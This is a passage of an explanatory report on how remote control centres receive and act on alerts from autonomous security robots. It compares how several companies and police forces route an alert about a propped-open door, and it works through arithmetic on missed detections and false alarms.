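# Remote human oversight of autonomous security robots: how control centres respond to alerts, and where that response falls short

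## What does a security robot do, and what is left to people?

A security robot is a mobile machine that patrols a site on its own, records what it senses and reports what looks abnormal. Businesses and public bodies use these robots in car parks, on campuses, in warehouses and offices and, more recently, around data centres. When a robot detects something abnormal, it sends an alert, a message that something may need attention, to a control centre. The centre is often far from the site and may belong to the robot company, the client, a monitoring firm or the police. People do most of the work from there. An operator (any person who watches, questions or steers a robot from a distance) checks whether the alert shows a real event and, if it does, calls a guard, a police officer or a fire crew to deal with it on site. Most public information about the service comes from the companies that sell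 it, whose descriptions are good evidence of what they designed a robot to do but weak evidence of how well it does it.

This division of labour is older than the companies that sell security robots. In 1989 the US Army and Navy began the Mobile Detection Assessment and Response System (MDARS) to put patrol robots in military warehouses and storage yards. *Early User Appraisal of the MDARS Interior Robot*, by Laird, Everett and colleagues, traces the programme to the need to get more out of a shrinking guard force. In 1994 its engineers Everett, Gilbreath and colleagues wrote in *Controlling Multiple Security Robots in a Warehouse Environment* that they wanted a system that "basically runs itself" until something unusual required a person. Software on the robot filtered the sensor signals, and only a confirmed intruder came up on the guard's console. By 2003 the design also covered the people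 on the ground. *Command and Control for Mixed Manned and Unmanned Security Forces*, by Carroll, Gilbreath and colleagues, describes a dispatcher who sends a patrol team to the spot, follows it on a map and can hand it control of the robot when it arrives. The first MDARS robot at a US nuclear site, in Nevada, began work on 30 September 2010, according to the US Department of Energy note *HSS Helps Pioneer “Robot” Patrol Technology*. Commercial machines followed within a few years. Knightscope, an American company founded in 2013, built robots for outdoor sites, and Cobalt Robotics launched an office robot in 2017. Gonzalez, writing in WIRED, placed the Cobalt machine in a growing class of robots for malls, museums and offices, which are more orderly than a home and less predictable than a warehouse.

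### The machines

Knightscope's K5 is a wheeled robot for car parks, campuses and walkways. Donaldson's *Knightscope K5 robot* gives its weight as 420 lb (about 190 kg), its height as a little over 1.6 metres and its top speed as 3 mph, a walking pace. Four cameras near the top give it a 360-degree view, and it also has a thermal camera, four microphones, a loudspeaker and strobe lights. It navigates with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and with sonar, motion sensors and wheel counters. Software combines these readings into a map and locates the robot on it. The K5 relies less on satellite positioning, which works poorly indoors and between tall buildings. It needs smooth ground and can climb ramps of up to 20%. Its successor, the K7, is meant for rougher and larger sites and has a planned speed of up to 10 mph. RoboticsTomorrow's *Knightscope Unveils the All-New K7 Autonomous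 Security Robot* (2025) put the first limited deliveries in the second half of 2026, and Knightscope's 2026 product page still lists the K7 as under development.

Indoor robots also run on wheels, but their makers had to make them tolerable to the office workers who are around them every day. Cobalt covered its robot in fabric and gave it a touch screen that employees can use to video-call a remote operator. According to MIT Technology Review's *Security Robots Get a Designer Makeover*, the robot builds its map with lidar and depth cameras, and the company adds the positions of doors and windows. A badge reader lets employees identify themselves. The robot returns to its charger every hour and keeps sensing while it charges.

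Most four-legged security robots are versions of Spot, made by the American company Boston Dynamics. Asylon, a security firm in Philadelphia, adapts Spot for patrols and sells it as DroneDog, with thermal and optical cameras and support from a remote control centre. Buyers choose these robots partly to cope with bad weather and difficult ground. ASIS International, the professional body for security managers, describes a bank that turned to Asylon after its earlier robots struggled with snow, wind and rain on its campus. But four-legged robots are expensive. Fortune (2026) reported that a Spot costs $175,000 to $300,000, depending on the client's needs, whereas Donaldson quotes Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, on rental charges of $650 to $5,500 a month across the company's machines.

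### What the robot does alone, and where it stops

Once engineers have set up the site, all of these machines can follow a route, steer around obstacles and return to the charger without help. They also compare what they sense with what should be there. Oates, Greensmith and colleagues (2010), in *The Application of a Dendritic Cell Algorithm to a Robotic Classifier*, divide the task into two well-known robotics problems. The first is planning a route that keeps the chance of missing a relevant event low, given that a robot can be in only one place at a time. The second is classification, or separating important events from normal ones. The early MDARS robots classified events in stages. They stood still, because movement is easier to detect from a stationary camera, and when something moved in the picture, they used their other sensors to assess whether it was a person.

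Commercial robots perform more tasks. The K5 detects people and reads number plates, and its thermal camera can pick out an early fire, a recently driven car or a person in the dark. Cobalt's robot has smoke and carbon dioxide detectors and looks for open doors, water leaks and objects that have moved. It can also drive up to a person and ask for a badge. Spot can pass through automatic doors, including those with access control, once the site has connected them. Boston Dynamics told The Robot Report that Spot had opened 2,500 doors for 18 trial customers, but that figure doesn't show how often it failed.

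A security robot usually does little when it finds a person. Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update* describes a patrol mode in which Spot pauses, turns on its lights, takes close-up, panoramic and thermal pictures, triggers an alert, then leaves the person and resumes its route. Anything further, such as following the person or asking what they are doing there, depends on an operator or another part of the system.

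According to its specification, the K5 has wheels, a loudspeaker and four strobe lights, and no other means of acting on its surroundings. It cannot hold a thief or put out a fire that its thermal camera has detected. Its lack of weapons is a choice. Li calls arming the robots a "bright red line" that he will not cross, because a company asking for public trust should not be "tasing anyone, shooting anyone". Among the military engineers, however, Carroll and colleagues wrote of giving commanders unmanned vehicles with both lethal and less-than-lethal force. The robots that went to Nevada carried no weapons, and the DOE had to correct a website that said they had live missiles.

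The remaining limit is in judging intent. A camera can show that a person is in a corridor at two in the morning, but the picture alone may not show whether that person is an intruder or an employee working late. Cobalt, now Cobalt AI, uses this intruder-or-employee example in *Human-in-the-Loop Robotics Demonstrates the Power of Partnership*.

### Why the companies left judgement to people

The original commercial argument for security robots is based on what guards do. In *Cobalt Robotics Introduces (Mostly) Autonomous Mobile Security Robot* (March 2017), Ackerman observed that guards spend most of their time doing almost nothing. Even in a break-in or a fire, he noted, their main responsibility is "making the right phone call as quickly as possible", and they don't usually deal with the situation themselves. If that is right, a robot only has to move around the building, notice anything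 unusual and tell someone.

Travis Deyle, Cobalt's co-founder and then its chief executive, made the same case to Ackerman from the client's side. Indoor guards traditionally "observe and report", and many security policies forbid them to confront an intruder. The robot would do the observing, without the lapses of a guard who gets bored or falls asleep, and would bring in a remote human "pilot" by video call to make the hard decisions. One pilot could look after many robots, and Deyle estimated that the whole service would cost one-fifth to one-third as much as a traditional one. There was little evidence yet for this sales estimate. MIT Technology Review reported in the same month that the first robots were about to go to paying customers.

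There was an engineering motive too. Cobalt AI argues that a robot supported by a person is cheaper to develop and simpler to deploy than one that must handle every unusual case alone. This is plausible because rare and ambiguous cases are the hardest to program, and a trained person can deal with many of them by asking a question.

The argument depends heavily on the word "right" in Ackerman's phrase. Knowing whom to call and what to tell them is harder than making the call, because it takes a judgement about what is going on, and a guard in the building has more information for that judgement than a camera picture provides. A guard can also do small physical jobs, such as shutting a door or meeting the fire crew at the entrance, which a description of the work as observing and reporting leaves out. The 2017 observation therefore supports the claim that a robot can do a large part of a guard's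 shift, but it does not establish that a distant operator can do the rest as well as a guard would.

In *The Autonomous Security Force*, its 2026 product page, Knightscope gives a second reason for keeping people involved: a machine "cannot make the judgment call that matters, or carry the authority to act". Better software may one day tell someone working late from a burglar, but it would still lack the authority to order anyone off the premises. In the same material, however, Knightscope advertises software that resolves 90% of events before any person looks at them. Dismissing an alert also takes judgement, so the company has already moved some of the judgement to the machine. The 90% figure does not show how many of those dismissals were correct.

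### Three levels of control

Descriptions of these robots use "autonomous" loosely, so it helps to ask who is in control at a given moment. In teleoperation, a person drives the robot remotely, using its cameras to see. A guard using MDARS could do this with a joystick at the console, for instance to look more closely at a disturbance.

Under supervised autonomy, the robot moves and senses by itself, and a person steps in when the robot signals a problem or something goes wrong. For example, Security Magazine reported that the Nevada robots patrolled independently and needed direct action from the operator only to assess what they came across. Most of the commercial services described above also work this way.

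Full autonomy means that a machine completes a task, including any decisions, with no person involved. In security, this exists for small tasks. Knightscope describes a stage at which cameras direct one another, robots move towards a signal and an automatic voice warning plays, all without human intervention. Donaldson equates the K5's operation with "Level 5" autonomy, but on the scale for self-driving cars that term means driving anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. A robot that keeps to mapped, smooth sites does not meet that standard, and the scale does not cover who decides what an alert means.

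A robot's level of autonomy can change several times in a night. In the system that Carroll and colleagues describe, a robot patrols at random until an exceptional event occurs. The software then assigns the robot to a guard's console, and the guard takes direct control. When the guard releases the robot, it resumes its scheduled mission.

### Keeping the robot running and judging what it has found

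People in control centres keep the robot working and judge what it has found. Keeping it working means freeing it when it is stuck, restarting it after a fault and watching its battery. Everett and colleagues' examples of events that called for attention in the first MDARS design include an intrusion alarm, which is a security matter, and a lost robot, a failed diagnostic test and a low battery, which are problems with the robot itself.

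Much of the work left to people can be mechanical, as a 1998 trial at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama showed. Guards there ran the system themselves after about two hours of training. When a robot crossed a crack in the warehouse floor, the jolt sometimes triggered its bumper switches and stopped it, and a guard had to press a button to restart it. Sometimes a wheel dropped into a crack, and if remote steering failed, somebody had to walk over and lift or push the robot out. Laird and colleagues report that navigation was otherwise dependable, with only three cases of a lost robot after the guards took over, though some guards refused to use the system at all.

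At Anniston, a fault in the machine also became a security problem. After several months of good service, a robot began to report intruders with high certainty when nobody was there. Dust from worn electrical brushes had shorted a circuit in its rotating sensor. The guard at the console had to assess a reported intruder when the robot actually needed repair. On other occasions, the robot on patrol ran low on power and went to its charger before the second robot was scheduled to start, which left the warehouse with no patrol.

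Companies today may assign different people to monitor a robot's health and to watch its security pictures. Donaldson reports that Knightscope monitors its robots' health remotely, while the pictures go to police dispatchers or assigned officers, or to the company's own analysts if a private client cannot watch continuously. The analysts are an optional part of the contract, so a promise of round-the-clock monitoring may cover only the robot's health, such as its battery level. Clients who want someone to watch the pictures have to check that the contract includes it.

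### Reliability, delay and accountability

This arrangement divides work that one guard used to do among a robot, a remote operator and whoever can reach the site. A failure at any stage can defeat the whole service, since the robot may not detect an intruder or the operator may dismiss a real alert. Each handover also takes time, and a correct decision is of limited use if the guard arrives after the thief has left. If something goes wrong, the robot company, the monitoring staff and the client can each blame a different part of the service, so it matters who had the duty to act and who is accountable for the result. Assessing a service's reliability, delay and accountability starts with tracing how an alert gets from the robot to a person who can decide what to do.

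## How does an alert get from the robot to someone who decides?

Robot companies, clients and police forces have at least four ways of dividing the work that follows an alert, depending largely on who has staff at a desk at night. These arrangements differ in who verifies the alert, who speaks to the people on site, who decides what to do and who goes to the site.

In a hypothetical case, it is 2 a.m. and someone has propped open a side door of an office building. The person inside could be a burglar, a contractor or an employee working late, and gives no convincing explanation, so somebody has to go to the door. A hand-off happens each time the event reaches another person who has to act on it, and the count ends with the person who sets out for the door. Calling to check a fact and moving the robot don't count, because the same operator stays in charge.

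### The robot company staffs the centre

Cobalt calls its operators security specialists. About 70% of them work in a command centre in Provo, Utah, and the rest elsewhere in the United States, according to *How can I trust Cobalt's Security Specialists to elevate the human judgment*, a client guide from Cobalt Robotics, as Cobalt AI was then called. One of the two roles the guide describes is the pilot, who keeps the robots on their patrol schedule. If an unexpected obstacle stops a robot, the pilot checks that the area is safe and guides the robot to a point where it can carry on. The pilot also changes the route at the client's request, for instance to avoid a special event.

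Cobalt's software labels each event the robot detects. An event analyst checks the label and compares the event with the client's criteria for that site. If the client needs to know, the analyst chooses between an entry in the daily security report, a notice in the client's app, an email or a phone call, depending on how serious the event is.

Specialists may never have visited the buildings they look after, so much of their local knowledge has to come from the post orders, the client's written instructions for each kind of event. New specialists spend their first week on online lessons, small-group teaching and practical exercises, then learn on the job with working robots. A client with stricter rules can insist on specialists who have passed its own background checks. It can also have its own staff speak through the robot.

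The robot's software recognises that the propped door should be closed and sends a picture to the command centre. As Cobalt Robotics describes the procedure, a specialist confirms the alert before anyone tells the client. The specialist then dials into the robot and asks the person inside what they are doing there. If the answer is unconvincing, the specialist phones the client. Where the client has its own control centre, staff there send a guard, so the alert passes from the robot to the specialist, then to the client's centre, then to the guard, which makes three hand-offs. At a smaller site, the specialist may reach a building manager who comes in person, which makes two.

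Cobalt Robotics' *Human and machine work together for a more safe and secure workplace* describes two real events involving propped-open doors. At 5:14 one morning, a robot came upon a man propping open the front doors of an office. He told the specialist that he and his boss were there for electrical work and had to bring in equipment. The specialist followed the post orders and phoned the facility manager, who confirmed that the men had permission. The specialist then asked the man to keep the door shut. On a weekend night at another office, a robot found a door propped open at 10:20 p.m. The specialist called the building manager while checking the area for people, and the robot stayed at the door until building security arrived at 11:05. A delivery driver had forgotten to shut the door.

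Cobalt chose these stories to promote its service, and both ended harmlessly, so they are weak evidence of how often the procedure works. But the first story shows why a picture and a conversation may not be enough. The specialist could ask the electrician what he was doing, but needed the facility manager to confirm he was allowed to do it.

The chain can also start with an alarm from a fixed system. Cobalt Robotics' *What is the Cobalt Access Control Monitoring integration?* describes robots that drive to the site of an alarm raised by the client's door system and inspect it. If the robot finds a real incident, it escalates to an operator in the client's control centre and stands guard. If it finds nothing wrong, the alarm is closed automatically. Cobalt AI's current product page, *Cobalt® Security Robot*, promises that specialists verify events, so a client should ask whether this includes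 automatically closed alarms.

Salesforce, a business software company, has gone further with the Cobalt robots at Salesforce Tower. Its paper *The New Frontier of Physical AI* describes how the company's Agentforce software handles problems with doors. The software looks up who is on shift, picks the technician on duty and messages them on Slack. The robot goes to the door, where it can talk to employees, and stays until someone relieves it if nobody can secure the door. Salesforce claims that only 1% of these events now go to a person, down from 100%, but it sells the software and does not explain how the technicians fit into that 1%. For the propped door, this could leave a single hand-off, from the software to the technician, but nobody would have checked who was inside before the technician set out.

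Knightscope's 2026 model has more steps, and the company offers to staff most of them itself. Knightscope divides the work into seven levels, of which three are automatic, two belong to remote staff and two are physical:

1. Robots, towers and fixed cameras detect something.
2. Software sorts the events and closes the routine ones.
3. Machines coordinate with one another and can play an automatic warning.
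4. A remote analyst verifies every event that the software has passed on. The analyst can also conduct a talk-down, which means speaking to a person on site through the robot's loudspeaker, and help to coordinate the dispatch.
5. A remote team leader assesses the risk and has the authority to escalate.
6. A guard on site responds, with directions from the remote team.
7. The police take over when the event meets the legal threshold.

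In this model, the propped door would probably lead to an alert about a person rather than about the door. Knightscope's list of alerts that operators receive from its robots includes people in the wrong place or at the wrong time, number plates, unusual heat and suspicious devices, but not open doors. A K5 outside the building or a camera at the entrance would have to detect the person. A recorded warning might then play before anyone had looked at the picture, whether the person was a burglar or an employee working late. If the software passes the event on, it goes to the analyst, then the team leader, then the guard, which makes three hand-offs. If the leader calls the police instead, the emergency dispatcher adds a fourth.

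Only parts of this seven-level model are in service. Knightscope lists the K5, the remote team and its guards as available. It lists Signals, the software meant to join all seven levels, as under development, along with the K7 robot and the H1, a set of wearable sensors for guards.

Knightscope has also changed its account of what the analysts check. The remote team, now called Mission Intelligence, was first called Risk and Threat Exposure, or RTX. When RTX launched, talk-downs and virtual tours of the property were standard, but alert verification was an optional premium service, according to Security Journal Americas' *Knightscope adds risk analysts to monitoring offering*. Knightscope's *Stop Drowning in Security Alerts with Mission Intelligence* (2025) states that a trained analyst reviews every alert, with "No auto-clear", and its brochure *RTX Risk & Threat Exposure* (2026) repeats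 the claim. Yet in the seven-level model of the same year, software closes most alerts before an analyst sees them. These descriptions are hard to reconcile unless "every alert" means every alert that the software has let through. In the case of the propped door, this determines whether a person ever looks at the picture, so a client would need the contract to specify which alerts analysts review.

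Problems with the robot itself go to a different team. Knightscope's *KNOC! Transforming Physical Security Technology Service* (2023) describes the Knightscope Network Operations Center (KNOC), whose staff respond when a robot stops, loses its position or develops a hardware fault. They fix what they can remotely and pass harder problems to engineers or service teams. Clients can reach them through a chat window in the KSOC, the web interface for watching and directing the robots. If a K5 loses its position on the way to the propped door, the KNOC deals with the robot, and somebody has to tell the analyst handling the security event that the robot isn't coming.

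### Two centres in series

On Citizens Bank's campus in Rhode Island, a DroneDog and a drone take turns patrolling for about 16 hours a day. Security Management's *Prioritizing Patrols* reports that the DroneDog looks for doors that are ajar, people who seem to be loitering or hiding, and vehicles that are overheating or have been left running. An alert goes first to an analyst at the control centre of Asylon, the robot company, who phones the bank's own control centre on the campus. The bank's staff then decide on the response, such as sending an officer to a propped door or, in a serious case, calling the police.

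The 2 a.m. event involves three hand-offs: from the robot to Asylon's analyst, from the analyst to the bank's centre, and from the centre to an officer. Calling the police instead adds a fourth, because the call goes through the emergency dispatcher. The procedure in Security Management's account does not include a talk-down, so the officer at the door would probably be the first to speak to the person inside.

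Asylon's analyst passes alerts to the bank's staff, who decide what to do, but the analyst also decides how serious each event is. Damon Henry, Asylon's chief executive, explained in the Boston Dynamics webinar *Leveraging Robotics for Smarter Perimeter Security Inspections* that the company agrees tiers of events with each client before the service starts. A tier 2 event, such as a hole in a fence, may need only an email or a text message to local staff. A tier 1 event calls for a guard and possibly the police or other emergency services. A propped door alone might well be tier 2, but a propped door with a stranger behind it should be tier 1. An analyst who misses the stranger could therefore send an email that nobody reads until morning, and until then the bank's staff would not know there was anything to decide.

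In the same webinar, the regional security lead of Bayer Crop Science described how the two centres worked together at a seed farm on Maui. Close to midnight, a DroneDog's thermal camera detected a brush fire up to three-quarters of a mile from the site. Asylon's centre phoned Bayer's centre, which had the fire department sent out, and the robot kept its cameras on the fire while Bayer considered whether to move equipment. On another occasion, the robot found feral pigs heading for valuable crops. After Asylon called, Bayer sent its own guards and contacted the US Department of Agriculture, with which it has a contract for wildlife control. These are a satisfied customer's stories at a sales event, but they show what a second centre can add. Bayer's staff knew about the contract and the value of the crops, and they could watch the robot's video themselves instead of relying on a description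 over the phone.

Asylon's centre, in Philadelphia, had more than 30 analysts across all shifts at the time of the webinar. The same people watch the video and restart robots that get stuck, whereas Knightscope divides these jobs between departments. The centre's staff include licensed drone pilots, according to Asylon's *Robotic Security Operations Center*.

These operators can also send the robot out themselves. Hodgens, an application expert at Asylon, lists three uses for a security robot: a routine tour, a response to an alarm from another system, and a special mission ordered from a remote command centre. If the propped door had an alarm contact, its alarm could come first, and the robot would then go to check.

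The second centre is not always necessary. ASIS International reports that when a woman tried to take spools of copper cable from a site patrolled by a DroneDog, an operator watching the robot's video alerted the guards there. If an operator can call a guard directly, the alert about the propped door needs only two hand-offs.

Asylon has also started to add software to the chain. In March 2026, Business Wire carried an announcement that video from Asylon's robots could feed into a platform from Thrive Logic. An AI agent on the platform watches the video continuously and can raise an alert and notify the people concerned when it detects conditions the client has defined. Depending on how the client sets it up, a notification could reach the client's staff before an analyst has verified the alert.

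A new service from Alert 360, an American alarm company, also uses two centres, neither of which belongs to the client. In October 2026 Alert 360 began to resell a robot that Asylon monitors from the first centre. The second is Alert 360's own in Tulsa, Oklahoma, where the company says its staff respond around the clock to burglary, fire, medical and other alarms from thousands of homes and businesses. Alert 360 advertises that it monitors its customers itself instead of outsourcing the work, but with the robot, Asylon does the first part of the monitoring.

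Two outside centres can cover a client that has no night staff, and Alert 360's staff are used to dealing with emergency services. But staff at both centres work off site and cannot be expected to know which contractors are due that night. In the propped-door example, the alert would pass from the robot to Asylon, then to Alert 360, then to a guard or a contact at the client. That is three hand-offs, or four if the police are sent. The service is too new to have a track record.

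### The client or the police watch

The chain is shorter if the robot's alerts go directly to people who can send someone. One robot that works this way began its first public trial on 19 June 2026 at Terminal Bersepadu Selatan, a large interstate bus terminal in Kuala Lumpur, where the company that manages security, Soulsec, already has guards. In The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL’s bus terminal*, Soulsec's chairman explains that the robot alerts a controller in the control room when it detects, for example, an unattended bag or someone smoking. The controller assesses the situation, can give passengers instructions through the robot's loudspeaker, and dispatches the nearest guard. The robot has a compartment for a small fire extinguisher, a first-aid kit and a defibrillator, so the guard could find equipment already at the scene.

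With the same arrangement in the office building, an alert about the propped door would be handed off twice, from robot to controller and from controller to guard. Both people work for the same company on the same site, so the controller has a good chance of knowing whether cleaners or electricians are in the building. This account comes from the head of the company running the trial and describes what the robot is meant to do. He also presents the robot as an addition to the guards, so the terminal still pays for people to be there at night.

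Dubai Police have a similar design for the street, a driverless four-wheeled patrol vehicle called the DPR2, developed with the company Micropolis. It looks for wanted people and number plates, and for behaviour such as fighting, theft or carrying a blade. When its software detects a suspected crime, it automatically alerts the police Operations Room, whose officers take whatever action is needed, according to Gulf News' *Robotic patrol can detect wanted individuals, vehicles and suspicious activity* (2026). Because the police own the robot, nobody has to persuade them to act on its alerts.

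But a propped door is not on the list of things the DPR2 detects. The robot would alert officers to the person inside only if it recognised a wanted face or something that looked like a crime. The alert would then go to the Operations Room, and from there to a patrol. An officer described the vehicle to Gulf News at an exhibition stand during the World Police Summit 2026. That description is good evidence of the intended procedure, but not of how well it works on the street.

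In US police forces that lease a K5, emergency dispatchers or assigned officers can watch its video live. Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) describes the video only as "available", and a dispatcher with callers waiting may not have it open. An alert on the dispatcher's screen is a better safeguard. Police in Huntington Park, California, had such alerts under a three-year lease that the city agreed in November 2018 for $240,000. According to *What the Watchbot Sees*, the robot compared faces and number plates with police databases and alerted police staff to any match. A stranger at a propped door who was not in a database would produce no match. If a dispatcher noticed the stranger on the video, there would be two hand-offs, first to the dispatcher and then to a patrol officer. There would be only one if an assigned officer was watching and went in person.

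All of this depends on somebody being at the desk, and many buyers of security robots have nobody there. Knightscope created a service, Knightscope+, for sites that lacked the resources to receive and respond to the robots' alerts. Nobody at these sites was watching the cameras or the alarm system either, which the company attributed to a lack of budget rather than need. At such a site, a robot could correctly report the person at the propped door at 2 a.m., and the alert could go unopened until morning.

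Knightscope+ filled the gap with the company's own operators. Knightscope and the client first held a call to write post orders for each robot, which listed the people to contact and the steps to take for each type of incident. When an alert came in, an operator opened all the robot's cameras and judged whether the alert was valid. The operator could then stop the robot, sound its alarm, play a message or speak to the person directly. If that was not enough, the operator contacted the emergency services or a private guard, as the post orders required. The RTX analysts now do similar work.

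A client with its own control centre may instead want to buy only the tools and make the decisions itself. Cobalt AI's *News & Updates* announces a version of the company's monitoring software for clients that run their own control centres, who keep control of the response.

### Fixed cameras come first

In the arrangements above, the robot usually finds the problem on patrol. Undaunted, an Atlanta start-up that launched in January 2025, often sends the robot after an alert instead. At GE Lofts, an apartment complex in the city, one robot dog patrols inside the gate and another patrols the perimeter, but fixed cameras raise the alerts. A resident told FOX 5 Atlanta, in *'It was pretty cool'*, that a team logs into the cameras when residents go to bed and verifies the alerts. If the team sees something suspicious, it sends a robot. An operator can then speak to the person through the robot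 and contact the authorities. The company describes the team as a certified remote monitoring centre, according to Hoodline's *Atlanta Robo Dog Stalks Castleberry Hill, Sends Trespassers Running* (2026).

Here the robot is part of the response. A person looks at the event before the robot moves, and the robot then provides a closer view, a loudspeaker and a 120-decibel alarm. The operator doesn't have to wait for it before acting. The founder, Bryan Dinner, told WSB-TV that when staff saw somebody trying to break into cars at another Atlanta complex on 22 May 2026, they called the police and deployed the robots. The police confirmed that officers at the scene spoke with the robot's operator, who helped them identify the suspect. This is one of the few parts of these procedures confirmed by someone other than the seller or its client, and it shows that an operator can still help after handing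 an event over.

If the office building has cameras of this kind, the camera alert reaches an operator, who sends the robot to the propped door and speaks to the person inside. If that fails, the operator calls either a local member of staff, which brings the total to two hand-offs, or the police, which brings it to three because the call goes through the emergency dispatcher. If no camera covers the side door, nobody sends the robot. Henry, of Asylon, argued in the webinar that lorry yards have many such blind spots, and that a robot on patrol can look between the vehicles. Undaunted's robots also patrol, and Dinner said in Hypepotamus' *Undaunted, A New Startup From The Atlanta Ventures Studio, Takes on Security* that the robot system can itself notify the remote team. The company therefore does not depend entirely on fixed cameras, though the process at GE Lofts starts with them.

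The operator may work in another country. *Flock-Connected RoboDogs*, a blog post by Hunyar that is very critical of Undaunted, quotes Dinner as telling the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that clients can have operators in the United States or the Philippines, and that most properties choose the Philippines because of the price. At another Atlanta apartment complex, the robot dog's operator works from Bogotá, Colombia, and also watches more than 30 fixed cameras, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *AI-powered crimefighting dog 'Beth' patrols Atlanta apartment complex*. Operators don't need to be nearby to see the pictures or use the loudspeaker, but distant operators depend even more on the post orders to know who belongs in the building and whom to call.

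### The propped door in each arrangement

Each extra call in the chain adds a point where someone may not answer or may describe the event badly. But it can also bring in the one person who knows that an electrician is due at five in the morning, so a shorter chain isn't always better. The table shows how the propped-door alert would travel under each of the main arrangements, assuming that the robot or camera detects the person and that no software closes the alert.

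| Arrangement | Who verifies | Who speaks to the person inside | Who decides | Who goes | Hand-offs | Status of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Cobalt's specialist | The specialist, through the robot | The specialist under post orders, then the client | Building manager or guard | 2 (manager) or 3 (guard) | Company description, with two cases that Cobalt selected |
| Knightscope, seven levels | Remote analyst, after software has filtered the alerts | A recording, then the analyst | Remote team leader | Guard or police | 3 (guard) or 4 (police) | Company description; Signals, K7 and H1 under development |
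| Asylon at Citizens Bank | Asylon's analyst | Probably the officer at the door | The bank's control centre | Bank's officer or police | 3 (officer) or 4 (police) | Described by the bank and Asylon |
| Alert 360 with Asylon | Asylon's analyst | Depends on the agreed procedure | Alert 360's centre or the client | Guard, client's contact or police | 3 (guard or contact) or 4 (police) | New in October 2026, with no record yet |
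| Kuala Lumpur bus terminal | Controller on site | The controller, through the robot | The controller | Nearest guard | 2 | Trial, described by the security contractor |
| Dubai Police | Officers in the Operations Room | Probably the officers who arrive | The Operations Room | Police patrol | 2 | Police description at an exhibition |
| K5 leased to US police | Dispatcher or assigned officer | Dispatcher or officer | Dispatcher or officer | Police officer | 1 (assigned officer) or 2 (dispatcher) | Trade magazine's description |
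| Undaunted | Remote operator, from the fixed cameras | The operator, through the robot | The operator | Local staff or police | 2 (staff) or 3 (police) | Described by the company and a resident; police confirmed contact with an operator in one case |

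## How much does the robot miss, and how often is it wrong?

All the arrangements compared above begin with an alert, but a robot can fail to raise one. A miss is a real event that produces no alert, or whose alert a person or program wrongly discards. A false alarm is an alert raised when there is no real event. A client needs both rates to judge a robot, but no company that sells security robots appears to publish either. The available substitutes are some arithmetic, two research prototypes, and two independent tests of commercial machines that produced no error rates.

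### Why fewer false alarms tend to mean more misses

Detection software typically scores each shape in a picture for how likely it is to be, say, a person, and raises an alert only if the score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts from shadows and blowing rubbish, but makes the software more likely to miss a burglar who is half hidden behind a van.

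In July 2022, the US Army Research Laboratory tested four-legged robots from three companies on actors at a site in Maryland. According to Childers, Millemaci and colleagues (2022), in *DEVCOM ARL FY22 Industry Autonomy Technology Assessment (IATA) Final Report*, one system reported only detections with a confidence above 50%. In one run it detected a pedestrian with 51% confidence, so with a threshold of 55% it would have reported nobody.

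Checking the same place repeatedly helps, but there is still a trade-off between missed anomalies and false alarms. In *Collective Anomaly Perception During Multi-Robot Patrol*, Madin, Lawry and Hunt (2023) simulated eight robots patrolling a building with 40 checkpoints, one of which held a real anomaly. The robots' sensors had a fixed chance of being wrong at each visit, and robots that came within five metres of each other combined their findings. Several of the ten patrol methods led the group to agree on the real anomaly in more than 90% of runs. But with a 5% sensor error, one of these methods also produced an average of about six false anomalies per hour-long run, while the most cautious method produced far fewer than one. When robots met frequently, both correct findings and errors spread quickly. Madin and colleagues suggest that a user may prefer a method that is good but not the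 best at detecting anomalies if it produces fewer false positives.

Better equipment can reduce both missed detections and false alarms. In the Army test, one robot lost track of an actor who crouched, but kept track of him when the operators repeated the run with the camera zoomed in. With the same equipment, though, whoever sets the alert threshold chooses whether the client gets more missed detections or more false alarms.

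### A night of 2,000 scenes

In an invented example, a fleet of robots judges 2,000 scenes in a night, of which 2 show real events. The software detects 90% of real events and wrongly raises an alert for 2% of harmless scenes. On average, it produces 1.8 true alerts (90% of 2) and about 40 false ones (2% of 1,998). Operators receive about 42 alerts, and about 4% of them are real.

The cause is the base rate, meaning how common real events are among the scenes the robots judge. Improving detection barely raises the share of alerts that are real. Even if the software caught every real event, that share would be below 5%, because nearly all the alerts come from the 1,998 harmless scenes. This gives the fleet's owner a strong reason to add a filter that throws out false alerts before anyone sees them. Suppose the filter removes 90% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones.

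| Average per night | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 1.8 | 1.71 |
| False alerts | 40 | 4 |
| Alerts that reach an operator | about 42 | about 6 |
| Share of those alerts that are real | 4% | 30% |
| Share of real events missed | 10% | 14.5% |

Over a year, operators receive about 13,000 fewer false alerts, so the service seems much better to them. But of the 730 real events the fleet encounters in that year, it misses about 106, up from 73.

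That trade-off could still be worthwhile, since operators who review 40 false alerts a night will make mistakes of their own. But operators cannot correct the 33 extra misses, because these never appear on their screens. A manager who judges the system by how many of its alerts turn out to be real will not see those misses either, only the improvement.

### What it would take to check the 90% claim

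Knightscope advertises a filter of this kind. It says on its product page that 90% of the alerts from older security systems are noise, and that its software will "auto-resolve" that noise. The 90% is therefore the share of noise among incoming alerts, before the software sorts them.

If 100 of 1,000 alerts are real, software that closes 900 alerts could close only the false ones, or it could close 850 false alerts and 50 real ones, missing half of the real events. Knightscope could truthfully advertise either result as settling 90% of alerts. In its brochure *RTX* (2026), the company also promises fewer false alarms, again without giving a rate.

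An audit of the alerts the software closes should be possible, because Knightscope promises that its system will log every decision the software makes and let clients export the log. An auditor could mix a random sample of closed alerts with alerts the software passed on, and have people judge them all without knowing which were which. The company would then have to publish how many of the closed alerts were real.

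The sample would have to be large. In the invented example, the filter discards about 36 alerts a night, and only about one in 400 of them is real. An auditor who checked 100 discarded alerts would have a 78% chance of finding no real ones. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 400, the auditor would have to check about 1,200 and find no real ones.

Even a large audit would find only events that had raised an alert. To measure the rest, testers would have to send people into a site at known times, some upright and some crouching, in good light and bad, and count how many the robots report. Knightscope would also have to publish the number of false alarms per robot per night at the same settings. Otherwise it could report a low miss rate from a sensitive setting and a low false-alarm rate from a strict one.

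### Two research prototypes

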